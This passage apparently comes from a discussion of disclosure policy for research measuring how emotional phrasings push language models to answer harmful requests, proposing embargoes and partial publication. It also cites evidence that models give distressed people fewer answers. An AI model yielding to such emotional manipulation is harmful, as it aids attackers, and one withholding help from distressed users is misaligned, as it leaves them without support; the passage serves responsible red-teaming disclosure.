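
For harmful requests, researchers could give affected developers a few months' notice and then publish the rate for each tone, the number of attempts, the scoring rules and the margins of error. If the emotional openings are ordinary phrases written before the test, researchers could also publish all of them without revealing which worked best on which model. Other researchers could then repeat the experiment, but an attacker would still have to search for the most effective ones. Auditors and verified researchers could see the results for individual wordings, and developers could see those for their own models.

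Evidence that a model gives distressed people fewer answers doesn't need an embargo. It is of little use to an attacker, and clinics and crisis lines need it before they choose a model.
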